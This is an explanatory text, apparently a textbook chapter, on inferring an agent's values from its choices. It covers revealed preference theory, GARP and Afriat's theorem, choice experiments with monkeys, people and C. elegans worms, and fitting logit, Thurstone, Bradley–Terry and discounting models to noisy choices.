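# Inferring what an agent values from its choices

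## What is being inferred: choice, preference, utility and value

Value inference means estimating what an agent values from its choices. An observer records which options the agent chooses and looks for values that would explain those choices. Economists do this with shoppers and insurance buyers, neuroscientists with monkeys and mice, and AI researchers with language models. The method is most useful when the agent cannot report its values, or when nobody has good reason to trust its report. The persistent difficulty is that an agent's choices also have causes other than its values.

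### Two drinks

A thirsty monkey sits in front of a screen and chooses between cherry juice and apple juice several hundred times a day. The numbers that follow are invented. When offered 1 ml of each, the monkey chooses cherry on 90 of 100 trials. When the experimenter raises the apple offer to 2 ml, it chooses each juice equally often, and at 3 ml of apple it chooses cherry on only 10 of 100 trials.

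A *choice* is the monkey touching one picture when it could have touched the other. A *preference* is a ranking of one option over another. It cannot be observed directly, so the observer infers from the 90 trials that the monkey prefers cherry to apple at equal volumes. A preference inferred from choices is called a revealed preference. A stated preference is one that the agent reports without having to accept the option it names. People can state preferences and monkeys cannot, but Pastor-Bernier, Volkmann and colleagues (2020) warn in *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* that poor introspection, faulty memory or careless reporting may distort what people say. It is disputed whether a preference exists before the choice or forms at that moment, and calling it "revealed" need not imply that it existed beforehand.

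*Utility* is a number assigned to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. *Subjective value* is the worth of an option to a particular agent at a particular time, as opposed to its physical amount or its price. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021), monkeys kept consuming two rewards that sated them to different degrees. Their choices shifted against the reward that had sated them more, which means that a millilitre of it had become worth less to them.

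To get from values to choices the observer needs a *choice rule*. In words it is simple enough: animals choose more valuable options more often than less valuable ones, as Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) put it in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*. A common way to make the rule exact is

P(cherry) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_cherry − V_apple))),

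where each V is a subjective value and β is the noise parameter, which says how sharply choice probability responds to a difference in value. Let a millilitre of apple be worth 1 unit, and let the value of apple grow in proportion to its volume. The even split at 2 ml is the *indifference point*, the pair of options that the observer takes as equal in value, so 1 ml of cherry must be worth 2 units. At equal volumes the difference is then 1 unit, and a 90 per cent share for cherry requires a β of about 2.2. The same β yields 10 per cent at 3 ml of apple, which is what the monkey did. The observer now has a small *fitted value function*: a formula from an option's attributes (here, flavour and volume) to its subjective value, with parameters estimated from choices.

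Real options have more parts than this. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues gave 24 people repeated choices between two bundles, each containing some of a fatty, sugarless milkshake and some of a sugary, low-fat one. On about a fifth of the trials, pumps delivered both parts of the chosen bundle into the participant's mouth. The experimenters held one bundle fixed, varied one milkshake in the other, and fitted an S-shaped curve to find the amount at which the participant chose each bundle half the time. Joining several such points gives an indifference curve, along which a person gives up some of one milkshake for more of the other with no change in preference. If participants had attended to only one of the milkshakes, the curves would have run parallel to an axis. Instead, the curves were sloped and orderly, and they correlated with the same people's bids for the bundles in an auction-like task.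 A single scale of value therefore described choices between two-part drinks quite well.

### Order and distance

An indifference curve needs only *ordinal* utility, which represents only the order of the options. If the monkey prefers cherry to apple and apple to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent its preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1, or any other numbers in the same order.

With *cardinal* utility, the distances between the numbers also have meaning. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. One way to infer cardinal utility is from choices involving gambles. Suppose the monkey is indifferent between apple for certain and a coin flip between cherry and water. If it maximizes expected utility (the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability), the utility of apple must be halfway between the other two. Utilities of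 3, 2 and 1 still fit, but 100, 2 and 1 do not. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out this approach in 1944.

The choice rule above is another way to estimate distances, since it turns a 90 per cent share into a gap of a definite size. But a differently shaped curve would turn the same share into a different gap, and the trials alone do not show which curve is right.

### From Samuelson to the orbitofrontal cortex

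In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson complained that even the most modern analysis of demand showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". Economists at the time widely believed that utility could not be measured, and Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, explains the programme that followed as an attempt to free economics from unobservable entities. Samuelson started from restrictions on purchases. For example, a shopper who buys basket A when she could afford B must not, at other prices, buy B when she could afford A. He hoped to derive everything that ordinal utility theory implied about demand from such restrictions.

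Samuelson only partly succeeded. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added a stronger condition and proved that Samuelson's theory and ordinal utility theory had the same implications for demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Wong (2006), in *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, reports that economists generally agree that Houthakker's proof brought the programme to a successful end. But as Beck observes, a project meant to eliminate utility ended up supplying the tools for deriving it from choices. This may have bothered Samuelson less than is usually supposed, since Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, finds that he advocated ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938.

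Revealed preference theory reversed the order of explanation. In the older theory, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes it, preference comes first and choice follows from it. The newer theory starts from choice and treats the preference ordering as a formal representation of it. An economist can then say that a shopper behaves *as if* she maximized a utility function, without saying what goes on in her head.

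Neuroeconomists look for value in the brain. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) begin from the claim that economic choice entails computing and comparing subjective values. If so, researchers could look for those values with an electrode. They have looked mostly in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* distinguishes three kinds of cells in monkeys choosing between juices: cells whose activity varies with the value of one offer, cells that signal which juice the animal chose, and cells whose activity varies with the value of the chosen offer. Weak electrical stimulation of the region disrupted the comparison of values but did not change the offer values. When Kuwabara and colleagues silenced the corresponding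 area in mice, the relative value of the juices shifted erratically and choices became more variable.

These interventions are good evidence that the region takes part in choosing. The claim that its cells encode the quantity in the fitted function needs separate evidence, because some utility function will describe any consistent choices, whether or not neurons compute it.

### Preference as pattern or as cause

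A disagreement about what a preference is underlies the change of method. On the behavioural reading, saying that the monkey prefers cherry summarizes what it chooses or would choose. On the mental reading, the preference is a state of the monkey that combines with its beliefs to cause the choice.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives the best case for the behavioural reading. People choose from habit, impulse, obligation or long deliberation, and rats and pigeons presumably choose through other psychological processes. Yet the same formal apparatus fits the choices of people, rats and pigeons, provided that they respond consistently to what they register about their options. A theory that doesn't specify the mental causes of choice keeps this generality.

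Thoma adds an argument about how options are described. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, when she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. No consistent ranking of "coffee" and "tea" fits both mornings. The options need more detailed descriptions, such as "coffee on a day without a meeting", with further clauses for the quality of the tea and whether the milk is running low. Ordinary explanations cite a taste for coffee or a wish for calm nerves. There is little reason to think that people also have attitudes to options described in such detail, so Thoma concludes that the detailed ranking is better understood as a record of choice.

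The philosopher Daniel Hausman is the best-known defender of the mental reading. He defines preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations, which Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, glosses as judgements that one thing is better than another, all things told. Angner thinks that economics can do without an explicit definition. The strongest argument for Hausman's view is that the same choice can come from different preferences when beliefs differ, so choice alone does not fix preference. Beck repeats Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado. An observer who infers that Sam prefers wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly. Equating preference with choice also prevents preferences from explaining choices. If preferring cherry just *is* choosing cherry, the preference cannot have caused the choice.

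Defenders of the behavioural reading have replies to both points. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, allows beliefs only in the description of the options, as in "Sam chose what Sam took to be avocado". Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, argues that one can explain a choice by showing how it fits a larger pattern, without naming a cause. Beck finds the reply about belief unstable. The agent believes that an option has countless features, and Thoma's rule is to include those that would change the choice. Beck says these are just the features that the agent's preferences track, so the rule brings back the agent's motives under another name. Thoma could answer that an experimenter needs no theory of motive to find these features, because they can be found by adding and removing them and watching what the agent does. That seems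 right as an account of laboratory practice, but it means the list of options is already partly a finding about the agent.

How much the choice between the mental and behavioural readings matters depends on the purpose. Okasha (2015) prefers the mental reading for describing how agents choose and holds that the behavioural one is indispensable for saying how they ought to choose. Beck favours a functional version of the mental reading, on which a preference is whatever internal state plays the right causal role. That version can cover a monkey as well as a person, which removes much of the advantage that Thoma claims for the black box. It also makes a function fitted to choices a claim about the mechanism that produced them. Suppose an observer meets the coffee drinker only on days without meetings and fits a function that always ranks coffee above tea. The function summarises her past choices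 perfectly but is false as a claim about the mechanism. It is also false as a claim about what she *would* choose, which Thoma's own definition of preference includes.

Amartya Sen's objections apply whichever reading one takes. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. For example, a guest might take the small glass from a tray of small and medium ones, but the medium glass when the tray also holds a large one. The reversal looks irrational until one learns that the guest is avoiding the largest glass out of politeness. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, adds that agents often have to choose before they have finished judging. Laboratory tasks usually require a response on every trial, so a monkey that splits its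 choices evenly between two drinks may value them equally or may have no settled ranking of them. Adding a few drops to one drink should shift the monkey's choices toward it if the values are equal, but may have no effect if the monkey has no settled ranking.

### Wanting and liking

The number that accounts for the monkey's choices does not measure how much the monkey enjoys the juice. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* notes that "subjective value" in economics refers to what an individual chooses, not to conscious pleasantness. Psychologists call the pull of a reward *wanting* and the pleasure of having it *liking*. Economists similarly distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in choice, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels when it happens.

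Wanting and liking usually go together, because agents tend to choose what they expect to enjoy. They differ when the expectation is wrong, or when a craving outlasts the pleasure, as with a smoker who still reaches for cigarettes that no longer taste good. Choices are evidence of wanting, but evidence of liking has to come from elsewhere, such as ratings given while a drink is in the mouth. Even behaviour that looks like enjoyment may only show that the animal expects a reward. The monkeys in McGinty (2019), *Overt Attention toward Appetitive Cues Enhances Their Subjective Value*, licked before the juice arrived, while a picture that signalled it was still on the screen, and they were more likely to do so the longer they had looked at the picture.

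### The redder drink and the faster reach

Suppose the picture for cherry juice is red and the picture for apple juice is pale yellow. Redness is a *stimulus confound*: a feature of the options, such as identity, size, position or brightness, that varies with value and could produce the result credited to value. A monkey that cared nothing for flavour but was drawn to red could have produced every figure given earlier. If a red picture adds 1 unit to the value of whatever volume it signals, 1 ml of "cherry" is again worth 2 ml of apple, with the same 90, 50 and 10 per cent. Pairing the red picture with apple juice would help separate the two explanations, which the indifference point cannot do, however precise it is.

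Pastor-Bernier and colleagues controlled for one such feature by switching the bundles between the left and right of the screen, so that a habit of pressing one key would not be mistaken for a preference. They kept the colours fixed, with blue for the fatty milkshake and red for the sugary one. Both bundles displayed both colours, so an attraction to red could not have favoured either bundle outright, but it might have made the red bar count for more.

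Suppose the monkey also reaches faster for the cherry. This speed is a *consequence of value*, a change that value causes in the agent, as it can in attention, arousal or effort. Such changes make it harder to find value signals in the brain, because a cell that fires more on cherry trials may reflect how vigorously the arm moves. Swapping the pictures doesn't separate the two, since the monkey will soon reach faster for whichever picture now brings cherry.

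*Salience* is the strength with which a stimulus draws attention. A red picture may be salient because red is conspicuous or because a monkey has learned what reward follows it. In *Reward salience but not spatial attention dominates the value representation*, Zhang, Xie and Yang (2022) studied learned salience by showing two monkeys pairs of familiar pictures that predicted different amounts of juice and cueing them to attend to one picture in each pair. Orbitofrontal responses mostly followed the picture with the larger reward, even when the monkey was attending to the other. The location of attention therefore does not explain the signal, but the larger reward was also the more salient one, and value and salience are hard to distinguish when every outcome is good.

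The observer first tests whether the choices are consistent enough for any utility function to fit them. For purchases under a budget, the standard test is the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If the choices pass, the observer fits a value function and a noise parameter. A close fit could still reflect a liking for red rather than for the drink, so the observer next varies colour, position and effort separately from the drink. The observer then fixes the parameters and predicts choices that were not used in the fit. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues did a modest version of this by leaving out some of their data and checking the curves against it. It would be harder and more informative to predict from the juice choices how long the monkey will work at a lever for a sip of cherry.

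## Testing whether any utility function fits the choices

A consistency test only works if the choices could have been inconsistent. Researchers usually get such choices by giving the agent a budget to spend at set prices, then changing the budget, the prices, or both.

### Budgets, prices and the axioms

Suppose an agent has 8 to spend on apples, which cost 1 each, and oranges, which cost 2. It can have 8 apples, 4 oranges, or any mixture that costs 8. On a graph with apples on one axis and oranges on the other, these bundles form a straight line, the *budget line*, and the agent can afford every bundle on or below it. A change in relative prices tilts the line, and a change in the budget moves it in or out. The observer assumes that the agent prefers more fruit to less. The observer needs some assumption of this kind because, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed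 preference and revealed preference cycles*, an agent indifferent between all bundles could have made any purchases.

An agent that prefers more fruit to less has 8 to spend. When apples cost 1 and oranges cost 2, it buys 2 apples and 3 oranges. Then the prices swap, and it spends the same 8 on 3 apples and 2 oranges. At the first prices, it could have bought 4 apples and 2 oranges, so it must like the bundle it chose at least as much as that one, and strictly more than 3 apples and 2 oranges. At the second prices, it could have bought 2 apples and 4 oranges, and the same reasoning gives the opposite ranking. No utility function can give each bundle a higher number than the other, so none fits both choices.

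These purchases violate the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, Samuelson's rule against choosing each of two bundles when the other was affordable. The weak axiom compares only two purchases at a time, so it misses longer cycles. For example, an agent might spend 2 each day on one piece of fruit. It buys an apple when oranges cost 1 and pears cost 3, an orange when pears cost 1 and apples cost 3, and a pear when apples cost 1 and oranges cost 3. No two of these purchases violate the axiom, but together they imply that the agent prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, and pears to apples.

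A bundle is *revealed preferred* to another if the agent bought it when the other cost no more, and *strictly* revealed preferred if the other cost less. GARP rules out any chain of revealed preferences, however long, that leads from a bundle back to itself and includes at least one strict preference. When there are only two goods, any violation of GARP includes a pair of purchases that conflict directly, as in the apples and oranges example.

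### Afriat's theorem

An agent that maximizes an increasing utility function satisfies GARP. If its choices violated GARP, they would form a cycle in which each bundle had at least as much utility as the next and one had strictly more, so that bundle would have more utility than itself. Afriat proved the converse, that if a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, then some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains all of them.

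The proof works by finding two numbers for each purchase t: a utility level u_t and a positive number λ_t. For every pair of purchases s and t, these must satisfy

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of bundle s at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t).

*A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) explains that the economist Hal Varian interpreted λ_t as the marginal utility of income, the extra utility that one more unit of money would bring at those prices. For the inconsistent agent, both cost differences are 7 − 8 = −1, so the conditions become u_2 ≤ u_1 − λ_1 and u_1 ≤ u_2 − λ_2. Adding them gives λ_1 + λ_2 ≤ 0, which is impossible because λ_1 and λ_2 are both positive.

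Now suppose the agent had taken 4 apples and 2 oranges when apples were cheap, and 2 apples and 4 oranges when oranges were cheap. At the swapped prices each bundle would have cost 10, so both cost differences are +2, and the conditions hold with both u's equal to 0 and both λ's equal to 1. The observer can then define the utility of a apples and o oranges as

U(a, o) = min(a + 2o − 8, 2a + o − 8).

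When apples cost 1 and oranges cost 2, every affordable bundle satisfies a + 2o ≤ 8, so none scores above 0. The bundle the agent took scores exactly 0. The same holds after the prices swap, so the agent maximized U both times. This construction works for any number of purchases once the observer has suitable numbers. The hard part is showing that GARP guarantees such numbers exist. Dziewulski and colleagues do this by defining them one purchase at a time, each from those already defined.

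The constructed function can misrepresent the agent's tastes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes the function as the lower envelope of a finite number of flat surfaces, one for each purchase, and its values as only ordinal. Even the order can be arbitrary. In the consistent example, setting u_2 to 1 also satisfies the conditions and ranks the later bundle above the earlier one, although the two were never affordable at the same prices and budget. The function is also concave, but whenever any increasing utility function fits the purchases, a concave one does too, so passing GARP is no evidence that the agent gets less from each additional apple.

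### The size of a violation

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and real agents nearly always fail it if they make enough choices. In 1973 Afriat proposed a measure of how badly they fail. The observer multiplies each budget by a fraction e and treats the agent's bundle as revealed preferred only to bundles that the reduced budget would have covered. *Afriat's efficiency index* is the highest e at which the violations disappear.

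In the example, the agent spent 8 each time and the rival bundle cost 7. Both strict preferences remain at any budget above 7 and disappear at 7, so the index is 7/8 = 0.875. The purchases would therefore fit a utility maximizer that wastes up to 12.5 per cent of its budget. An index of 1 means no allowance for waste is needed. The index is not the share of choices that were consistent, since this agent scores 0.875 even though its only two choices contradict each other. It also depends on the worst cycle in the data, so an agent that makes one bad mistake in fifty choices can score the same as one that makes many equally bad mistakes.

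### Tests that random choosers pass

Consistent choices are informative only if the agent could easily have chosen inconsistently. When a shopper's income rises and prices stay the same, the old budget line lies entirely inside the new one. Choices from the two lines can't conflict, because the bundle chosen at the higher income was unaffordable at the lower one.

In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring the *power* of a test by simulating agents that choose at random from the same budgets and counting how many violate GARP. For the two budgets in the example, we can work out the answer by hand. The lines cross at 2⅔ apples and 2⅔ oranges. Choices conflict only if the agent takes fewer than 2⅔ apples when apples are cheap and fewer than 2⅔ oranges when oranges are cheap. An agent that picks a random point on each line does each with probability 1/3, so it violates GARP one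 time in nine. Adding more budget lines that cross gives the agent more chances to violate GARP.

*Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (Choi, Fisman and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which 93 students and staff at Berkeley each faced 50 budget lines, drawn at random so that the lines crossed often. Participants clicked on a point on each line to divide tokens between two accounts. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the tokens in that account counted. At the end, each participant received the earnings from one randomly chosen round, at 50 cents a token. Fifty lines make 1,225 pairs, so a careless participant had many opportunities to contradict an earlier choice. Most participants nevertheless came close to perfect consistency on the standard indices.

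They were consistent in different ways. Some always put nearly equal numbers of tokens in both accounts, which guarantees nearly the same payment whichever account the computer picks. One participant bet everything on the cheaper account when the prices were far apart but split the tokens almost evenly when the prices were close. An agent indifferent to risk would make those bets, and an agent that takes no risk at all would make the even splits, so no single expected-utility function accounts for both. Choi and colleagues fitted a broader function that allows for aversion to losses or disappointment, and more than half of the participants showed a significant degree of this aversion. Passing GARP therefore doesn't show what kind of utility function an agent has.

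Bronars's test also measures power only against random choosing. An agent that spends half its budget on each of two goods, whatever the prices, never violates GARP, because its purchases maximize the product of the two quantities. One of Choi and colleagues' participants came close to doing this, and they note that the behaviour is consistent with a logarithmic utility function. But equal spending falls at the midpoint of each budget line, so someone who clicked on the middle of every line without reading the axes would have produced the same data. The GARP test would not have detected this even if the budget lines had crossed more often.

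### Monkeys, juice and gambles

Monkeys vary their choices from trial to trial, so experimenters test the axioms on choice frequencies instead of single choices, as researchers do in random utility tests on language models. Pastor-Bernier, Charles Plott and Wolfram Schultz (2017) gave monkeys repeated choices between bundles of two liquids and concluded that the animals chose as if they were maximizing utility. The experiment included no prices or budgets, which they say would have made neuronal responses harder to interpret. The results are therefore not a strict test of GARP, but monkeys will sit through many more trials than people, and the experimenters used the extra trials to probe the indifference curves in other ways. Pastor-Bernier's group later used the same method with people and milkshakes.

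The experimenters tested transitivity with bundles that each contained more of one liquid and less of the other, because any animal that wants more to drink will rank bundles transitively if one always contains more of both. They also changed the number of bundles on offer, since adding a third should not reverse a preference between the original two. Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022) report in *Risky choice* that monkeys can meet this requirement too. *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* extends the comparison to neurons.

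Gambles allow a test of the stronger axioms behind expected utility. One of these, *continuity*, requires that if a monkey prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A monkey could violate continuity by choosing *lexicographically*, which here means always taking the option with the larger possible reward, however unlikely, and considering probability only to break ties. Its choices would be transitive, but no increase in probability could make up for a smaller reward.

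*Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* (Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues, 2021) tested four monkeys, each trained on more than 10,000 trials. The options ranged from guaranteed amounts of juice to gambles with three possible outcomes. The monkeys preferred A to B and B to C, and chose between B and a combined gamble that gave A with probability p and C otherwise. As p rose, all four went from preferring B to preferring the combined gamble, with an indifference point in between. No experiment could observe a strict violation of the axiom, since the switch might always occur between two probabilities that nobody had tried. But the results rule out lexicographic choice over the range of probabilities that a monkey could notice.

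The *independence* axiom is more demanding. Suppose option A gives 0.25 ml of juice for certain, while option B gives 0.25 ml with probability 0.6, 0.5 ml with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. Both options include a 0.6 chance of 0.25 ml. If the experimenter replaces that shared part with a 0.6 chance of nothing, A becomes a 0.4 chance of 0.25 ml and B becomes a 0.2 chance of 0.5 ml. A monkey that preferred A should still prefer it after the change, because both options changed in the same way. Economists call this a common consequence test. In a common ratio test, the experimenter multiplies the chances of winning in both options by the same fraction.

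Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues ran 18 tests of each type on each of three monkeys. Preferences reversed outright in only 9 of the 108 tests (8 per cent), and 8 of the 9 reversals came from one animal. Smaller but statistically significant shifts in choice frequency appeared in 46 per cent of tests. Not all of these shifts are violations, because scaling down the chances of winning also scales down the difference in expected utility, which should make a noisy chooser split its choices more evenly. The common consequence tests leave that difference unchanged, so the 41 per cent rate of shifts in those tests is the better estimate of how often the monkeys violated the axiom. The low rate of outright reversals may be partly due to the animals' long experience with the gambles.

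A model in which the monkeys weighted probabilities unevenly fitted the choices better than expected utility did. In *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*, Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023) found that people and monkeys made comparable risky choices. These results make it harder to measure cardinal utility with gambles, because the coin flip between cherry juice and water places the utility of apple juice halfway between theirs only if the monkey gives a probability of one half a weight of one half.

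### A worm at the border of two foods

In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) adapted the budget experiment to *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. They held each worm by the middle at the border between two streams of liquid. One carried *Comamonas*, a bacterium on which worms grow quickly, and the other carried *Bacillus simplex*, on which they grow somewhat more slowly. The worm could swing its head from one stream to the other. They used electrodes to count the contractions of its pharynx, the muscular pump in its throat.

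These contractions served as money, because a worm that makes one contraction in the *Comamonas* cannot also make it in the *Bacillus*. Doubling the density of a food halves the number of contractions needed to swallow a given quantity, so the researchers could set prices by diluting the bacteria. They tested 203 worms across seven combinations of densities. About half had spent the previous day on a plate with patches of both foods. Each worm fed for 12 minutes at a single combination of densities, because a longer session would have sated it.

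The average choices of both trained and untrained worms satisfied GARP. But the seven budget lines were a weak test, because simulated worms that chose at random passed it 87 per cent of the time. A set of 11 budget lines widely used with human participants is much stricter, and only 6 per cent of random choosers pass it. Katzen and colleagues predicted what worms would choose on those 11 lines by fitting a smooth curve to the seven average choices, but did not test worms on them. The predicted choices contained no violations, and when noise was added to them, at least 98 per cent of the simulated data sets still passed.

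This extension is only as reliable as the fitted curve. The noise reflected uncertainty about the averages, not the larger differences between individual worms. Also, each worm faced only one budget, so the experiment could not have detected an individual worm making inconsistent choices. It found that the average choices of different worms are consistent with one another.

Worms contract the pharynx at about the same rate in both foods, so how much of each they eat depends on how long the head stays in each stream, which depends on how far they bend it to each side. A pair of sensory neurons called AWC responds when the head passes from the better food into the worse. In earlier experiments, artificially activating AWC cut head bends short. Katzen and colleagues propose that AWC and similar neurons shorten bends into the poorer stream, while neurons that respond to the arrival of food lengthen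 bends into the richer one. They have not yet tested the whole circuit. AWC does not appear to signal utility, because its activity did not track the utility of the mixture a worm ate or any other measure of value the researchers tried.

Such a mechanism would satisfy GARP without comparing any bundles, as long as the share of contractions spent on a food never falls when that food becomes relatively cheaper. Suppose two budget lines cross, and *Comamonas* is relatively cheaper on the first. To violate GARP, the worm would have to eat less *Comamonas* on the first line than on the second. But it spends at least as large a share of its contractions on *Comamonas* on the first line, and each of those contractions brings in more of it, so the worm must eat more. The agent choosing between apples and oranges violated GARP because it spent a quarter of its budget on apples when they were cheap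 and three quarters when they were expensive.

Passing GARP does not show that an organism maximizes subjective value. Katzen and colleagues argue that an organism which maximizes utility also maximizes subjective value, since "it is reasonable to maximize only what is valued". But a worm with no sense of smell that swung its head evenly from side to side would spend half its contractions in each stream at every price. Like the person who clicks on the middle of every line, it would pass any GARP test on two goods, even though it could not tell the foods apart.

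The real worms were not doing that. They fed more from whichever stream became relatively denser, and they switched to *Bacillus* when the *Comamonas* was dilute enough. Training increased their preference for *Comamonas*. These results are better evidence of valuing than the GARP score, because they show that the worm's behaviour depends on the food and on its experience of it.

It is still unclear what the worms might be maximizing. If they were maximizing the amount of the better food, the total amount of food, or their expected growth, they should have fed almost entirely from one stream, but they usually ate from both. Katzen and colleagues suggest that worms may benefit from a mixed diet or may be checking whether better food has appeared in the other stream. They also allow that a worm may be unable to reverse a head bend quickly enough to stay in one stream. In that case, the apparent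 preference for variety in the fitted utility function would come from a physical limit on how the worm moves its head.

On the behavioural reading of preference, even the worm without a sense of smell has a utility function, the product of the amounts it eats of the two foods. But that function describes feeding at the border of two streams and may not hold elsewhere. Worms also forage by turning at random and by slowing down when they reach food, and Katzen and colleagues say that their result may not extend to these behaviours. Their worms also gathered on the *Comamonas* on open plates, more so after training, so the preference between the foods is not limited to the apparatus. Nobody has yet shown that the function fitted in the streams predicts how dense a patch of *Bacillus* must be to draw a worm away from *Comamonas* on a plate. If it did, that would be some evidence that the worm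 computes a value and uses it to guide different movements, whereas the consistency that lets an observer fit a utility function in the streams could come from a rule for bending the head.

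## Fitting a value function to noisy choices

Afriat's construction does not allow for mistakes, and it predicts new purchases poorly. Researchers who want to predict new choices therefore usually start with a formula for value that has one or two unknown numbers. They assume the agent sometimes takes the less valuable option, and look for the numbers that make the recorded choices most probable.

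### One fit from start to finish

Take the thirsty monkey again, with its invented figures. It chose 1 ml of cherry juice over 1, 2 and 3 ml of apple juice on 90, 50 and 10 of 100 trials. The observer first needs a value formula. Let each millilitre of apple be worth 1 unit and each millilitre of cherry w units, with w unknown. Next comes the choice rule. The one introduced earlier is the *logit* rule, which for any options A and B with utilities u_A and u_B is

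P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B))).

When β is zero, the agent picks at random. With more than two options, the rule gives each one a probability proportional to exp(βu). Psychologists call this rule *softmax*.

The observer can now work out how probable the monkey's actual choices would have been under any w and β. This probability is the *likelihood*, the product of the probabilities of all 300 choices. In a long experiment the product can become so small that a computer rounds it to zero. As Wilson and Collins (2019) explain in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, it is easier to add up logarithms:

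log-likelihood = sum over trials of ln P(the option chosen on that trial).

When β is 2.2, the log-likelihood is about −134 if w is 2 and about −160 if w is 1.5, so the monkey's choices are more than a hundred billion times less probable if w is 1.5. No other values of w and β give a higher likelihood than w = 2 and β = 2.2, because this pair reproduces all three choice frequencies.

Real choices never line up so neatly, so a computer has to search for the values that fit best. Most search methods start from a guess and adjust it until no small change improves the fit, so they can stop before finding the best values overall. Wilson and Collins advise starting from many random points and keeping the best result. An estimate at the edge of its permitted range is often a sign of a problem.

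### Thurstone, Bradley–Terry and the missing unit

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed an earlier choice rule in 1927. In his model, the value of each option varies from trial to trial around a fixed average, following a bell curve, and the agent takes whichever option is worth more at that moment. This gives

P(A) = Φ((u_A − u_B)/s),

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two momentary values, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Economists call this rule *probit*. The logit rule follows from the same story with a slightly different curve for the noise. The noise itself can stand for several things, including errors of perception, passing changes of taste and, when researchers pool many people, differences between them.

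The *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each option a single score and makes the log odds of choosing one option over another equal to the difference in their scores:

ln(P(A)/P(B)) = score_A − score_B.

This is the logit rule with β set to 1 and no formula for the utilities. It is convenient when options have no obvious attributes to measure, but it can't predict choices involving a new option because that option has no score yet.

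Thurstone's rule and the logit rule are hard to tell apart in ordinary data. Suppose an agent chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often. The logit rule predicts that it will choose A over C 88 per cent of the time, and Thurstone's predicts 89. The predictions differ more when choices are nearly certain, but few experiments have enough trials to detect the difference. If both rates are 99 per cent, the logit rule predicts that the agent will choose C over A about once in 10,000 trials, and Thurstone's predicts about once in 600,000.

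Under the logit rule, the 73 per cent figure implies a utility gap between A and B of 1 if β is 1, or 0.5 if β is 2. Doubling β and halving every utility leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so no amount of choice data can separate the scale of utility from the noise. Statisticians say that the two are not separately *identifiable*.

Researchers get round this by fixing a unit. They set β to 1 in Bradley and Terry's model, often set s to 1 in Thurstone's, and fix the value of a millilitre of apple juice in the monkey's formula. The choice of unit affects which comparisons the observer can make. Suppose a second agent chooses A over B only 62 per cent of the time. If the observer sets β to 1 for both agents, the utilities of A and B appear half as far apart for the second agent, but that agent may care just as much about the difference and be twice as noisy. Exchange rates don't have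 this problem, because the monkey's indifference point stays the same however noisy its other choices are.

### Twenty now or forty in a month

Delays show how much a fitted parameter depends on the formula around it. A common formula for *discounting*, the loss of value with delay, is the hyperbola

V = A/(1 + kD),

where A is an amount of money, D is the delay in days and k measures impatience. If a person is indifferent between 20 now and 40 in 30 days, then 20 = 40/(1 + 30k), so k is 1/30, or 0.033.

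This calculation assumes that 40 is worth exactly twice as much as 20. If utility is the square root of money, 40 is worth only about 1.41 times as much as 20. The condition becomes 1 + 30k = 1.41, and k falls to about 0.014. Measured by k, someone with the same indifference point is now less than half as impatient. The rest of their reluctance to wait comes from the second 20 adding less utility than the first.

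An exponential curve, V = A × exp(−rD), also fits the point, with r at about 0.023. The curves diverge at longer delays. For 40 in 60 days, the hyperbola with utility proportional to money gives a present worth of 13.3, and the hyperbola with square-root utility gives 12. The exponential gives 10, because value halves every 30 days. A single delay therefore can't distinguish these formulas, but several might. If discounting is exponential and utility is a power of money, however, 40 in 60 days is worth 10 now whatever the power, and even indifference points at several delays determine only the ratio between r and the power.

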